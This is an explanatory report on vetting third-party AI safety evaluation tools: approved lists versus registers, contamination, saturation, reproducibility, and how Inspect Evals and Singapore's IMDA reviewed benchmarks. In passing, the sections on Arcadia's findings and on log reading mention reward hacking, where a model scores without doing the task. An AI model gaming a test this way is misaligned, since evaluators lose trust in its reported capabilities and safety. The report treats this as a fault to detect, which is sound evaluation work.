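# Vetting Third-Party AI Safety Evaluation Tools: Criteria, Approved Lists and Their Errors

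## Evaluation tools, the lists that gather them and the ways a list can be wrong

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to learn what new models can do, and companies run them before they let a model deal with customers or patients. Most of these organisations borrow some of their question sets, programs and procedures from universities, public institutes and other companies, and they have to decide which to trust.

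Evaluators have many benchmarks to choose from. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents in which major developers reported test results between January 2022 and November 2025. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks first and to read the test items themselves where they can. Many organisations have neither the time nor the specialists for that, so they use a list that someone else has compiled.

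### Three kinds of tool

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likens it to a school exam in which every model gets the same questions and marking, and the questions stay the same over time. One example is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), whose multiple-choice questions test whether a chatbot has knowledge, in fields such as biology and chemistry, that could help someone make a weapon. A high score is a bad sign because it suggests the chatbot has this knowledge.

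*Testing software* gives the tasks to the model, collects and scores the answers, and keeps a record. One example is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released as open source in May 2024. The same benchmark can give different results on different software, because one program may word the instructions differently or read the answers more strictly. For example, a program that accepts only the letter "B" will mark "I would choose B" as wrong.

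An *assessment framework* is a written procedure or questionnaire that an organisation follows to find and manage the risks of an AI system, rather than software it installs. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a four-stage method for turning an organisation's objectives into a series of tests tailored to its case. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

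Programmers use the word "framework" for a software library, while managers use it for a written policy. The International Network defines an "evaluation framework" as a software library for querying models and logging results, and gives Inspect as an example. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, use the same phrase for documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a company sets out what it will do when its models reach certain levels of capability. A "list of approved safety frameworks" could therefore include programs, procedures or company policies, and hardly any check suits all of them. A reviewer can run a program to see whether it crashes, but has to judge a questionnaire by whether the people who fill it in find the risks that matter.

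### Makers, evaluators and listing bodies

Suppose a hospital group asks a consultancy to test a chatbot, and the consultancy runs a benchmark it found on a government website. The university team that wrote the benchmark is its *maker*, the consultancy is the *evaluator*, and the government office behind the website is the *listing body*. The term "third-party" can describe either an evaluator or a tool. A third-party evaluator is independent of the company that built the AI system, whereas a third-party tool is one that someone other than the evaluator made. An evaluator's independence does not determine the quality of the tool it uses.

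One organisation can also hold several roles. AISI released Inspect and says it uses the tool for many of its own evaluations. It also worked with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute on Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks that Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presented as a community resource. This is not improper, but a user who sees the institute's name in all three places has one organisation's judgement rather than three independent ones.

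The roles matter because a test result depends on all of them. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) identify at least five factors that together produce a score: the system under test, the software that runs the test, the effort put into drawing out the model's best performance, the population the test samples, and whether the model had seen the material before. The benchmark's maker chooses the tasks, but the evaluator usually chooses the software and the level of effort. A listing body that has examined only the benchmark can therefore vouch for only some of the factors behind a score.

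### What each kind of list promises

The publisher of a *catalogue* promises to help people find tools, and checks them only lightly before listing them. For example, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, accepts submissions from anyone to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* and states in a notice that it has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools.

A *register* is a list of pointers to tools. It records where each tool is and how to run it, while the authors keep and maintain the tools in their own repositories (online stores of code). The register's publisher promises that each pointer leads to the right place, but leaves the quality of the tool to its authors and users.

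The maintainers of a *curated library* review each tool, store the code themselves and repair it when it breaks, so users can expect the whole collection to work together. Inspect Evals grew as a library of this kind until 8 May 2026, when it stopped accepting code for new evaluations and began to register them instead, according to its *About the Register*.

An *approved list* is one whose publisher states that every entry has met set criteria. A ministry keeps an approved list if it tells its departments they may use any benchmark on a certain page because each has passed a published checklist, even if the ministry stores no code. How much weight that statement deserves depends on the checklist. "Approved" may mean that an expert panel read every question, or only that the tool has a licence and a working download link.

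### Wrong listings and wrong exclusions

A listing body can accept a weak tool, which is a *wrong listing*, or leave out a sound one, which is a *wrong exclusion*. Wrong exclusions include sound tools that a reviewer rejected and those that no reviewer examined.

Unless the review improves, a listing body that accepts fewer weak tools will tend to reject more sound ones, and vice versa. In a hypothetical case, reviewers mark 100 sound tools and 100 weak ones out of ten, and the listing body accepts every tool above a pass mark. Sound tools generally get higher marks, but the marks overlap because some sound tools have poor documentation and some weak ones look very professional.

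| | Sound tools listed | Wrong listings | Wrong exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 5 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Pass mark of 7 | 65 | 12 | 35 |
| A better review | 90 | 12 | 10 |

Raising the pass mark increases precision, the share of listed tools that are sound, from 69% to 84%. ItPowers recall, the share of sound tools that are listed, down from 90% to 65%. The International Network illustrates the same choice with software that screens job applicants. An employer may want high recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or high precision, to filter out unqualified ones. Only the last row of the table improves both. To achieve that, reviewers need evidence that better separates sound tools from weak ones, which they could get, for example, by reading the test items as well as the documentation.

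Gathering better evidence takes time, which also causes wrong exclusions. If a listing body with a fixed staff doubles the hours it spends on each tool, it will review half as many, and the tools still waiting for review will be missing from the list just like the rejected ones.

The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. Users of a weak tool may eventually run into its faults and complain. A sound tool that never appears on the list has few users to notice its absence, so a listing body that relies on complaints will probably underestimate its wrong exclusions. Which mistake does more harm depends on the reader. A few weak entries do little harm to a researcher looking for ideas, but they could do a great deal to a regulator about to clear a model for release based on one test.

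### What can be wrong with a tool

So far "sound" and "weak" have covered several different properties. The hardest to check is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A reviewer cannot determine this by reading the code. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, from a construct, which is abstract. For example, accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra is a criterion, and "mathematical reasoning" is a construct. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observe that people often make claims about the construct when the benchmark has measured only the criterion. Safety tests are especially prone to this problem because evaluators cannot carry out a biological attack in order to measure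 it. As CSET points out, evidence that a model can supply certain information does not show how easily a person could find it elsewhere, or whether it would make an attacker more capable.

*Contamination* means that test items were in the model's training data. Angulo and colleagues compare it to two students who both score 92% in an exam, where one reasoned through the questions and the other had seen the answer key, and the score alone cannot distinguish them. Test makers can keep their questions private, but the model may still have been trained on the published material they used to write them. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they often cannot tell whether contamination has occurred. A model that has memorised a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has memorised a test of good conduct looks safer than it is.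 Contamination also depends on the model as well as the benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark that is clean today may enter the training data the next time developers collect text from the web, and no prior approval can rule that out.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the result is R, their index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed high or very high saturation.

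That count depends on how much weight the index gives to the number of questions in a test. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, in their estimate of uncertainty, which gives an index of about 0.93, or "very high". Using all 400 would give about 0.24, or "low". When they varied this setting across their sample, roughly four benchmarks in five changed category, most of them to a neighbouring one. The ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same, so it is more reliable than the count. Saturation is not always a defect. If the test was valid, it may mean that the models have mastered the task. A saturated test of dangerous knowledge can still show that the leading models have that knowledge, but not which of them has more.

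A *pinned version* is one exact, unchangeable copy of a tool's code. Programmers identify it by a commit hash, a string of characters that changes whenever the code does. The Inspect Evals register requires the full 40-character hash. Without a pin, two evaluators can run different code and report results on what they think is the same benchmark, and people may download a different version of a tool from the one a listing body reviewed. However, a pinned copy keeps its faults until someone moves the pin to a corrected version. If the code fetches its questions from another website, those need their own pin.

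### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a listing body should do. Some want it to review every tool before listing it, since one careful review can spare hundreds of users from doing the same work badly. Others favour an open register with few conditions for entry, where the publisher provides information about each tool's quality and users choose for themselves. A third group would approve evaluators instead of tools, because a skilled evaluator will notice a faulty benchmark and even a good benchmark can be spoiled by careless use. A fourth would approve a tool only for a stated use, such as a specific version of a benchmark for comparing what chatbots know about virology. Supporters of this last approach can cite Keller and colleagues, who hold that a measurement's validity depends on its context and the claims it supports as well as on the instrument.

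Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether reviewers can recognise a weak tool at a cost that a listing body can bear. They have no settled standard to apply. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. An open register works only if users read the quality information, act on it and do not mistake a listing for an endorsement. The case for approving evaluators depends on whether skill makes up for a poor tool, and the case for approving uses depends on how much a benchmark's soundness varies between uses. All four approaches also face the problem that models learn the tests and toolmakers change the code after any approval.

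## The case for reviewing every tool before it is listed

Checking a benchmark properly means reading its questions, testing its answer key, running the code and looking through the model's replies. Few of the people who use a list can do this, but its publisher can hire specialists once and give everyone the result. If fifty organisations would each spend five hours on a hasty check, a listing body that replaces those checks with a thorough one taking 45 hours saves 205 hours overall.

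Users would also miss many faults even if they had the time, because a faulty tool can run without crashing and produce an ordinary-looking score. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which managed Inspect Evals under contract to AISI, asked users about problems with the library. Six AISI staff and two from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replied in detail. The "silent failures" that Arcadia listed afterwards included badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking, where a model collects the points without doing the task. Arcadia attributed these failures to incentives, since researchers write benchmark code for a paper and gain little from the slow work of making it reliable enough for uses such as testing a model before release.

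An error in one tool can also spread to others built on it. Arcadia quotes Michael Schmatz of AISI as saying that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skills, on the public copy in Inspect Evals. An error in that copy could have reached two governments.

In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) call the publishers of tool collections gatekeepers and argue that governments and international bodies have a duty to make sure the tools they host are fit for purpose. They note that the law often determines who is responsible for a product's quality in older industries, but that no such rules exist yet for AI tools.

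One of their main examples comes from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer hires 50% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, well below the threshold. The official guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions, and in June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned against relying on the threshold alone. Programmers have nevertheless written the 80% figure into fairness-testing software, which people now use outside hiring and outside the United States. Because the software runs and its arithmetic is correct, a user in another country who has never heard of the rule would have trouble seeing that the threshold does not fit the case. A reviewer who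 knows the field would see it quickly.

### What the World Privacy Forum asks of publishers

Kaye and Dixon want publishers to require thorough documentation before listing a tool. It should name the developer and the release date, report any validation tests, and explain where people should and should not use the tool, what it costs to run and what happens to users' data. They also suggest a version history and a way to complain. A single line stating that the fairness software was only for American hiring decisions would have deterred many of its users.

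The publisher should also state next to each tool who paid for it, who supplied it and who has a commercial interest in it. For some software, the notice may need to name everyone with authority to change the code. Disclosure takes little work, and it matters because a company could donate a benchmark on which its own models happen to do well.

Kaye and Dixon base the review on Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle from quality management. Reviewers first write down the tool's purpose, choose criteria and set the minimum acceptable quality. If they set that minimum only after seeing the results, they may be tempted to change it. They then run experiments, including deliberate attempts to break the tool. One such attempt, which Kaye and Dixon cite, showed that LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining an AI system's decisions, did not fulfil their stated purpose. Next, the reviewers check their own work,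 for example whether they tried enough datasets and settings, and bring in outside experts. Finally, they publish the results in language that non-experts can follow, improve the tool and start again.

Kaye and Dixon offer all this as a starting point for experiment, and they acknowledge how little anyone knows about applying existing quality standards to AI tools. Much of their evidence concerns software for measuring fairness and explaining decisions. Inspect Evals is the best source of practical experience with benchmarks. Its maintainers reviewed every submission from its launch in November 2024 until they stopped taking new code in May 2026.

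### How Inspect Evals reviewed a benchmark

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive helped run the library, and their 2025 paper, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describes its first eight months. By the end of that period, the library held more than 70 evaluations. Contributors rewrote other people's benchmarks to run on Inspect, so a reviewer had to consider possible errors in both the original benchmark and the new copy.

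The maintainers of Inspect Evals gathered candidates from technical reports, a newsletter and users' suggestions, and gave each one a priority and a difficulty score. They preferred benchmarks that other researchers had cited, that came from major laboratories or academic groups, and that were still difficult for leading models. They also looked for benchmarks with earlier results to compare against, and for subjects the library covered thinly. The project's *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, a guide in use by April 2026, told contributors to look for a published paper or widely used dataset, and for at least one published result.

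Selecting tools by these criteria takes little effort and keeps out many poor ones, but several of the criteria measure reputation. A sound new benchmark from an unknown group, with no citations and no earlier results, would do badly on most of them, so selection is likely to exclude some sound tools.

Volunteers did much of the work in five-week rounds, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Before writing code, each volunteer drew up a plan that covered the benchmark's scope, its scoring and how the volunteer would verify the copy. The manager and another volunteer then reviewed the plan. The later guide listed questions to ask at this point, such as how the benchmark's data was collected and labelled, whether models had probably trained on it, and what score a model would get by guessing. Guessing on a test with four options per question gives about 25%, so a score of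 27% means almost nothing. If a model can score 27% by returning blank answers, there is a fault in the scoring.

Volunteers worked in pairs and tested each other's copies on part of the data. They also wrote unit tests, small programs that feed a known input to one piece of code and check the output. A unit test for a scorer might supply "B", "(b)" and "I would choose B" and check that all three count as the same answer. Once written, a unit test takes almost no effort to repeat after every change, but it catches only the errors its author thought of.

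Reviewers also read logs by hand. A log is the full record of what the model received and did. They wanted to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, and to find broken tools and reward hacking. For example, if a faulty command line rejects every command in a test of hacking skill, the model scores zero and looks harmless. A reviewer can find the fault by reading the log, but not from the score alone.

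Finally, contributors checked whether the copy reproduced the original version's scores by running leading models on it. Abbas and colleagues set the tolerance at "+/-5% deviation", which could mean five percentage points or 5% of the score. If the published score is 60%, the first reading allows 55% to 65%, while the second allows only 57% to 63%.

Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset where they could, but they often ran a random sample instead, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and answers each question the same way every time. If a reviewer tests a perfect copy of the benchmark on 100 questions drawn at random, sampling alone will put the result more than five points off about one time in four. A faulty copy, on which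 the model would score 52% over all 1,000 questions, will still give a result within five points of 60% about three times in ten. The reviewer would need about 270 questions for a perfect copy to come within five points 95% of the time. If ten of the 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, a sample of 100 will include none of them about 35% of the time.

### When reviewers cannot reproduce a score

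Abbas and colleagues found that deviations from published results were fairly common, because authors often leave out details such as the temperature or the endpoint. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and an endpoint is the online service through which a program reaches a particular model. Opponents of full review have a fair point here, since a reviewer who gets 52% where the published score is 60% may simply have used other settings, or a model that its developer has since updated. Rejecting the benchmark would penalise poor record-keeping, and a listing body that did this routinely would lose many sound tools.

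The objection is decisive against failing a tool whenever the numbers differ, but Inspect Evals investigated deviations instead. Under the later guide, contributors were to document discrepancies and explain which ones they considered acceptable, such as small differences due to prompt formatting or randomness.

An investigation can start by measuring how much the score varies between repeated runs. Abbas and colleagues ran 100 random questions ten times each and calculated the average variance of the model's score on a single question, E[σᵢ²], and the variance between the questions' average scores, Var(x̄). They looked for a number of repeats, K, that makes E[σᵢ²]/K much smaller than Var(x̄). If the variance on a single question averages 0.10 and the variance between questions is 0.15, one run is too few, but five runs reduce the 0.10 to 0.02.

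The reviewer can then try several plausible temperatures. If the published score falls within the range of results, the missing setting may explain the gap. If the original code still works, running it alongside the copy with the same model, settings and questions is more informative. If the two versions agree with each other but not with the paper, the copy is probably faithful and the published score is the one that needs explaining. If they disagree, at least one probably has a bug, which the reviewer can look for by examining the questions on which they differ.

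Abbas and colleagues recommend a paired analysis for comparing two models, and the same method works for comparing two versions of a test. The reviewer takes the difference in score on each question, averages the differences, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. Suppose a model scores 60% on the original test and 55% on the copy, each with 400 questions. The results differ on 40 questions, with the model getting credit for 30 only on the original and 10 only on the copy. The 95% interval for the gap is about 2 to 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the reviewer treats the runs as unrelated, the interval widens to about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero, so the reviewer can't tell whether the versions differ.

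When some settings still can't be recovered, the accurate entry is "not reproduced, settings unknown", which leaves open whether the tool is sound. A listing body could require complete settings for new tools, but applying the same rule to older benchmarks would exclude sound ones whose records have been lost.

### Checks on what a test measures

A copy of a benchmark that matches the published score perfectly also contains every wrong answer in the original key, and it can measure the wrong thing as the original did. By April 2026 the maintainers had added a check for these problems to Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, which required contributors to submit an overall quality summary, a validity report and an analysis of the logs for each model they had tested. For a large run, they could analyse a random sample of 100 logs. The validity report covered whether the benchmark's name was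 accurate and whether its data and scoring were valid. A hypothetical "Bioweapon Assistance Test" made up of textbook biology questions should fail on its name, however good its code is.

The maintainers recommended that contributors use AI agents for this work, and had tuned their instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Contributors could write the reports themselves, but the maintainers warned that this would take a lot of effort. A human maintainer then reviewed the code, asked for corrections and decided whether to accept it. Agents make thorough review much less work. However, contributors were in effect assessing their own submissions, and an agent that overlooks one type of fault will probably overlook it in every benchmark. The maintainer could catch such a fault only by reading the questions as well as the code.

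AISI applied a separate standard to evaluations of autonomous systems, meaning AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, lists what developers had to deliver before AISI would accept an evaluation into its private collection. Scoring had to be fully automatic, and any custom tool or scorer needed unit tests. Developers had to supply a log in which a person or a leading model completed at least one task, or one in each category if the evaluation had several. They also had to run the evaluation on a leading model and read the logs for errors that might limit the model's performance. The documentation had to contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that people can search for in training data to check whether the test has leaked.

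A reviewer can verify most of these requirements from the submitted files. Black and colleagues recommend, but do not require, the measures that bear most directly on construct validity: limiting each evaluation to one capability and consulting an expert on how to do the task. Experts often have their own tools and shortcuts, and a designer who does not ask about them may set up the task in a way that badly underestimates what an agent could do. Black and colleagues also recommend tasks that models are unlikely to saturate for 12 to 24 months, and fixed copies of any websites the test relies on. A listing body that adopted only the requirements would get evaluations that run well, but with less assurance that they measure the right thing. Even the completed task is limited evidence, because one success in a category does not show that the other tasks in it work.

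### How Singapore chose its recommended tests

Singapore has twice published a list of recommended tests for language models, and both times it explained its choices. The first list appeared in *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, an October 2023 draft from the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The foundation's staff started with seven principles of AI governance and kept only those that a test of the model could address and that applied however the model was used. That left robustness, fairness and data governance. They then chose tests based on factors such as comprehensiveness, ease of implementation and scalability.

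The notes beside the entries refer mainly to the tools' use by others. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, the foundation noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it on their own models. For a fairness test based on the UCI Adult dataset, it noted both wide use and the limitations researchers had pointed out. The foundation gave careful reasons for its choice of subjects, but it justified individual tools largely by their convenience and popularity. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but it is weak evidence of validity, especially when the users are the companies whose models the test is meant to check.

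The second list is in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. Because public benchmarks vary in quality, IMDA selected "core benchmarks" for common situations, generally for their "thoughtful design", though it says they may still have limitations. Six of the ten benchmarks listed were still in development in January 2026, five of them at IMDA itself. Nobody could have reviewed the finished versions of those six, so their inclusion reflects confidence in their developers. IMDA also developed half the benchmarks it lists. It discloses this in the list, as Kaye and Dixon would want, but they would also look for outside reviewers.

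IMDA was more cautious elsewhere, naming no core benchmark for bias in decision-making or for leaks of confidential data because both depend too heavily on the application. There is also some evidence that testing informed the design of Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's testing software. Moonshot judges answers to one core benchmark, AILuminate, using a model called LlamaGuard, which missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives considered.

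Much of IMDA's other evidence came from consultation. More than 60 companies commented on the kit, and over 30 had taken part in an earlier testing pilot. IMDA took a similar approach to its second kit, for testing AI agents, launched on 14 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell AI systems, among the companies consulted. Consultation can establish whether guidance is practical, but companies commenting on a draft do not usually check the answer keys. The choices matter more now that Singapore plans to judge testing firms against guidelines such as the first kit, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

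The International Network's guidance leaves evaluators to check benchmarks themselves. It mentions Inspect and Moonshot as software with many benchmarks already installed, then tells evaluators to document how each candidate benchmark was built and validated, whether its difficulty suits the purpose, and whether it has enough varied questions.

### A full vetting procedure and its cost

A listing body could combine these practices into one procedure that runs from nomination to decision. The table applies this procedure to a 200-item question-and-answer benchmark. The hours are rough estimates, and the $100 limits come from Inspect Evals.

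| Step | What happens | Cost | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nomination | The nominator supplies the exact version, licence, documents, funders and intended use | 1 hour | Missing information, duplicates, no pinned version |
| 2. Conflict check | Reviewers declare ties to the maker and to companies whose models the tool tests | 1 hour | A listing body approving its own or a sponsor's tool |
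| 3. Review plan | Reviewers write down the claim they will test and the pass marks | 3 hours | Vague or inflated claims, pass marks that move later |
| 4. Code check | An engineer installs the pinned version, runs the unit tests and tries awkward answers on the scorer | 8 hours | Crashes, scoring bugs, unstable dependencies |
| 5. Item reading | A subject expert reads every question and answer, at three minutes each | 10 hours | Wrong keys, ambiguous or irrelevant questions |
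| 6. Trial run | An engineer runs leading models and reads 100 logs, at four minutes each | 7 hours and up to $100 | Broken tools, reward hacking, refusals counted as inability |
| 7. Reproduction | An engineer compares scores with published ones and investigates any gap | 6 hours and up to $100 | Faulty copies, undisclosed settings |
| 8. Validity judgement | Two reviewers separately judge whether the name, data and scoring support the claim | 6 hours | A working test that measures the wrong thing |
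| 9. Decision | A panel accepts, accepts with limits, returns or rejects the tool, and publishes its reasons and a date for the next review | 3 hours | Unexplained rejections, approvals that never expire |

In total, vetting one tool takes 45 hours and costs up to $200. A reviewer with 1,500 working hours a year could vet 33 tools a year, and would need nearly six years for the 190 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues counted. The order of the steps makes a large difference. If the first three, which take five hours, eliminate half of the nominations, the average review takes 25 hours and the same reviewer can handle 60 nominations a year. Reviewers should use these early steps to reject tools for missing information rather than for a lack of citations, because a new maker can supply the information but not the citations.

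A listing body short of money will be tempted to skip reading the test items, since this step takes the most hours and needs an expert. But it is also the step most likely to find a wrong answer key, because the code can run without errors and the score can match the published one even when the key is wrong. Evaluations of AI agents cost more to review because each task may need its own secure computing environment. They also often have few tasks, all different, and Abbas and colleagues report that an agent may fail every one. Someone then has to read the logs to find out whether the tasks were too hard or the setup was broken.

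Arcadia's accounts show that it sought a total of £90,000 for September to November 2025, enough for about three full-time posts, to maintain just over 90 evaluations. That is about £1,000 per evaluation per quarter for reviewing submissions, fixing bugs and making improvements. The AISI contract alone would have paid for 1.2 posts. Arcadia calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, to meet its response targets more than 80% of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45.

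Some of the AISI and CAISI staff who replied to Arcadia did not trust all the implementations, and users were still running their own quality checks on benchmarks that the maintainers had already reviewed. This weakens the claim that one review can replace fifty, although the reviewers were understaffed and often worked from small samples. A listing body could save users some of that effort by publishing the logs, the expert's notes on individual questions and the reproduction results along with its decision. A user who doubted the scoring could then check only the scoring, without repeating the other 40 hours of work.

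## The case for open registers that publish quality information

If users can read a reviewer's logs and notes, they may not need the reviewer's verdict. Supporters of open registers would drop the verdict and publish whatever anyone has found about each tool.

Supporters of open registers mainly argue that there are too many evaluations to vet in full. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluation, keeps an open store of test results that covers about 2,200 benchmarks. Fully vetting them at 45 hours each would take 99,000 hours, or 66 years for one reviewer. If early checks removed half of the benchmarks, the rest would still take about 37 years. Listed evaluations also need retesting, since Abbas and colleagues had to repeat their manual tests whenever an evaluation's code changed. If a library held 120 evaluations that each changed twice a year, and repeating the trial run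 and the reproduction took 13 hours each time, the work would occupy two full-time reviewers.

A register can also list sound tools before they are reviewed. It could publish 120 entries straight away, add one reviewer's 33 reports over the first year, and mark the other 87 entries as unreviewed. The reviewer could start with the most widely used tools, and people could still find the other 87.

Review before listing also tends to favour established makers. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, for example, the maintainers generally did not accept an evaluation designed by one person unless it had been published or adopted elsewhere, and they might turn one away if nobody had published a leading model's score on it. Abbas and colleagues themselves worry that central collections could lead to evaluation "monocultures" that miss important capabilities.

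Finally, a verdict of "approved" reveals little about what the reviewer found. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 request for funding, describes users who run benchmarks only to confirm that they have set up a new model correctly. An old, saturated benchmark with a well-known score suits these users well, and contamination hardly matters to them, but the same benchmark could be useless to someone measuring a dangerous capability. With a published list of the benchmark's faults, both kinds of user could choose well, whereas a single verdict would mislead one of them.

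### Why Inspect Evals became a register

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a handful of examples for users of Inspect. Two years later it held more than 120 evaluations. After trying full review, its maintainers concluded that they could not maintain quality and compatibility in a single package. On 8 May 2026 they switched to a register for new evaluations and kept the existing ones in the library. They attributed the change to two conflicts between things users want.

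Stability conflicts with ease of use. Users want an evaluation to give the same results next year, which means fixing the version of every software library it depends on. They also want to install the whole collection at once, but if one evaluation needs version 3 of a data library and another needs version 4, a single installation normally can't hold both. If the maintainers loosen the requirements, both evaluations will install, but an update to the library may change how they behave. Arcadia Impact had seen evaluations stop working when a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, moved to version 4.0.0, and warned that such changes could also alter an evaluation without anyone noticing. Giving each evaluation its own software environment would avoid the conflict, but the maintainers judged this still too awkward for users.

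Users install each evaluation on the register separately, so a change to one cannot break another, but this is less convenient. When UK AISI announced Inspect Evals, it promised that people could run complex benchmarks with a single command, whereas a register entry takes four commands to install and a fifth to run. The institute also hoped that a shared library would end the duplicated work and lack of peer review that came from each organisation keeping its own copies. Under the register, new code again goes into scattered repositories, so some of those problems may return.

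The maintainers also faced a conflict between quality and accessibility. Users wanted reliable evaluations, and the maintainers knew of no easy way to guarantee that without thorough checks. But requiring those checks for every submission placed an unreasonable burden on contributors, and the maintainers did not think it could scale as a way to help users find what they needed.

They cited other software projects that had faced similar problems, including Helm, a tool for installing programs on clusters of computers. Helm's maintainers kept its installation packages in one repository until it grew too large, then had package authors host their own and made the packages searchable through a central website, Artifact Hub. This precedent supports the stability argument for the change more strongly than the quality argument, because a broken installation package usually fails visibly, while a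 benchmark with a wrong answer key still produces a believable score.

### What a submission goes through

In June 2026, the Inspect Evals submission guide set three requirements for a benchmark kept in its author's own GitHub repository. The author had to include a `pyproject.toml` file so that standard software could install the benchmark, declare Inspect as a dependency, and label each task in the way Inspect requires.

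The maintainers listed four requirements that month on their page explaining the change. The extra one was to pin anything the evaluation downloads. This difference matters because the submission guide's checks cover only the version of the code. If the student followed only the guide and kept her questions on another website, she could pass every check and change the questions later.

Next, she writes a short entry file with a title, a description, the names of the tasks, and the address and exact version of her code. She can include test results. A command checks the file and generates the public page. She then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or refuse. She should first read the project's standards on scope, validity and scoring, according to the guide, but she does not have to meet them.

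A program then runs five checks. It confirms that the pull request adds no more than ten entries, that the file has the right format, that the repository is public, that the full commit hash exists in that repository, and that no other evaluation or task has the same name. Nobody can override a failure. The contributor has to correct the problem, and then the checks run again.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reviews the code next. It checks that each declared task exists, uses Inspect, and has a dataset and a scorer, which the guide calls "runnability". It also compares the title and description with what the code does, and looks for security problems such as cryptocurrency mining, password theft, or a setup that lets model-written code run directly on the user's machine. Failing any of these checks blocks the listing until she fixes the problem or a maintainer waives the block. If she thinks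 Claude has made a mistake, she can comment `/appeal`, which notifies the maintainers on Slack.

Safety tools in particular need waivers, because a legitimate test of hacking skill may contain commands that resemble an attack and credentials that look stolen. But the guide lets the maintainers decide what justifies a waiver, so users would need a public reason for each waiver to know whether a person had examined the danger.

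| Check | Consequence of a problem | Who can lift a block |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries, file format, public repository, commit hash, duplicate names | Blocks the listing | Nobody, so the contributor must fix it |
| Tasks exist, code has the parts it needs, description is accurate, no security problem | Blocks the listing | A maintainer |
| Name resembles that of another evaluation | Warning only | No block to lift |
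| Standards on scope, validity, scoring and version numbers | Does not affect the listing; maintainers plan to inform users | No block to lift |
| The author's own test results | Do not affect the listing; users see them on the page | No block to lift |

The check on the description comes closer than any other blocking check to testing construct validity. Claude might object if someone titled a set of textbook questions "Bioweapon Assistance Test". If the author renamed it "Textbook Biology Questions", the entry could pass even if half of its answers were wrong.

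When the student improves her benchmark, she updates the commit hash in the register. Under the guide, this means she vouches for the new version, so the assurance comes from her rather than the listing body. Claude reviews the entry again if she changes the code version, tasks, title or description, but not if she changes only the test results. Those results can come from an older version of the code than the one users install, although the entry records which version produced them.

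### Whether the quality information has appeared

The usefulness of such a register depends on what it publishes beside each pointer. In June 2026 the maintainers promised in their submission guide to publish, "over the coming weeks", information on how well each evaluation met the standards. They were less definite in their account of the change, where they wrote that they were considering more checks and might show the results as a combined score or a checklist.

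The *Hangman Bench* page in Inspect Evals shows what an entry contained that month. The benchmark tests whether a model can play the word-guessing game, and the submission guide used it as an example for contributors to copy. The page gives the exact version of the code and advises users to review the repository before they run it. It also reports one trial of 100 games, in which a small model, GPT-5 nano, scored 93%. That result is useful because it shows that stronger models can gain at most seven points. The page has no quality score, checklist or validity report. The general index of Inspect Evals contained only descriptions in June.

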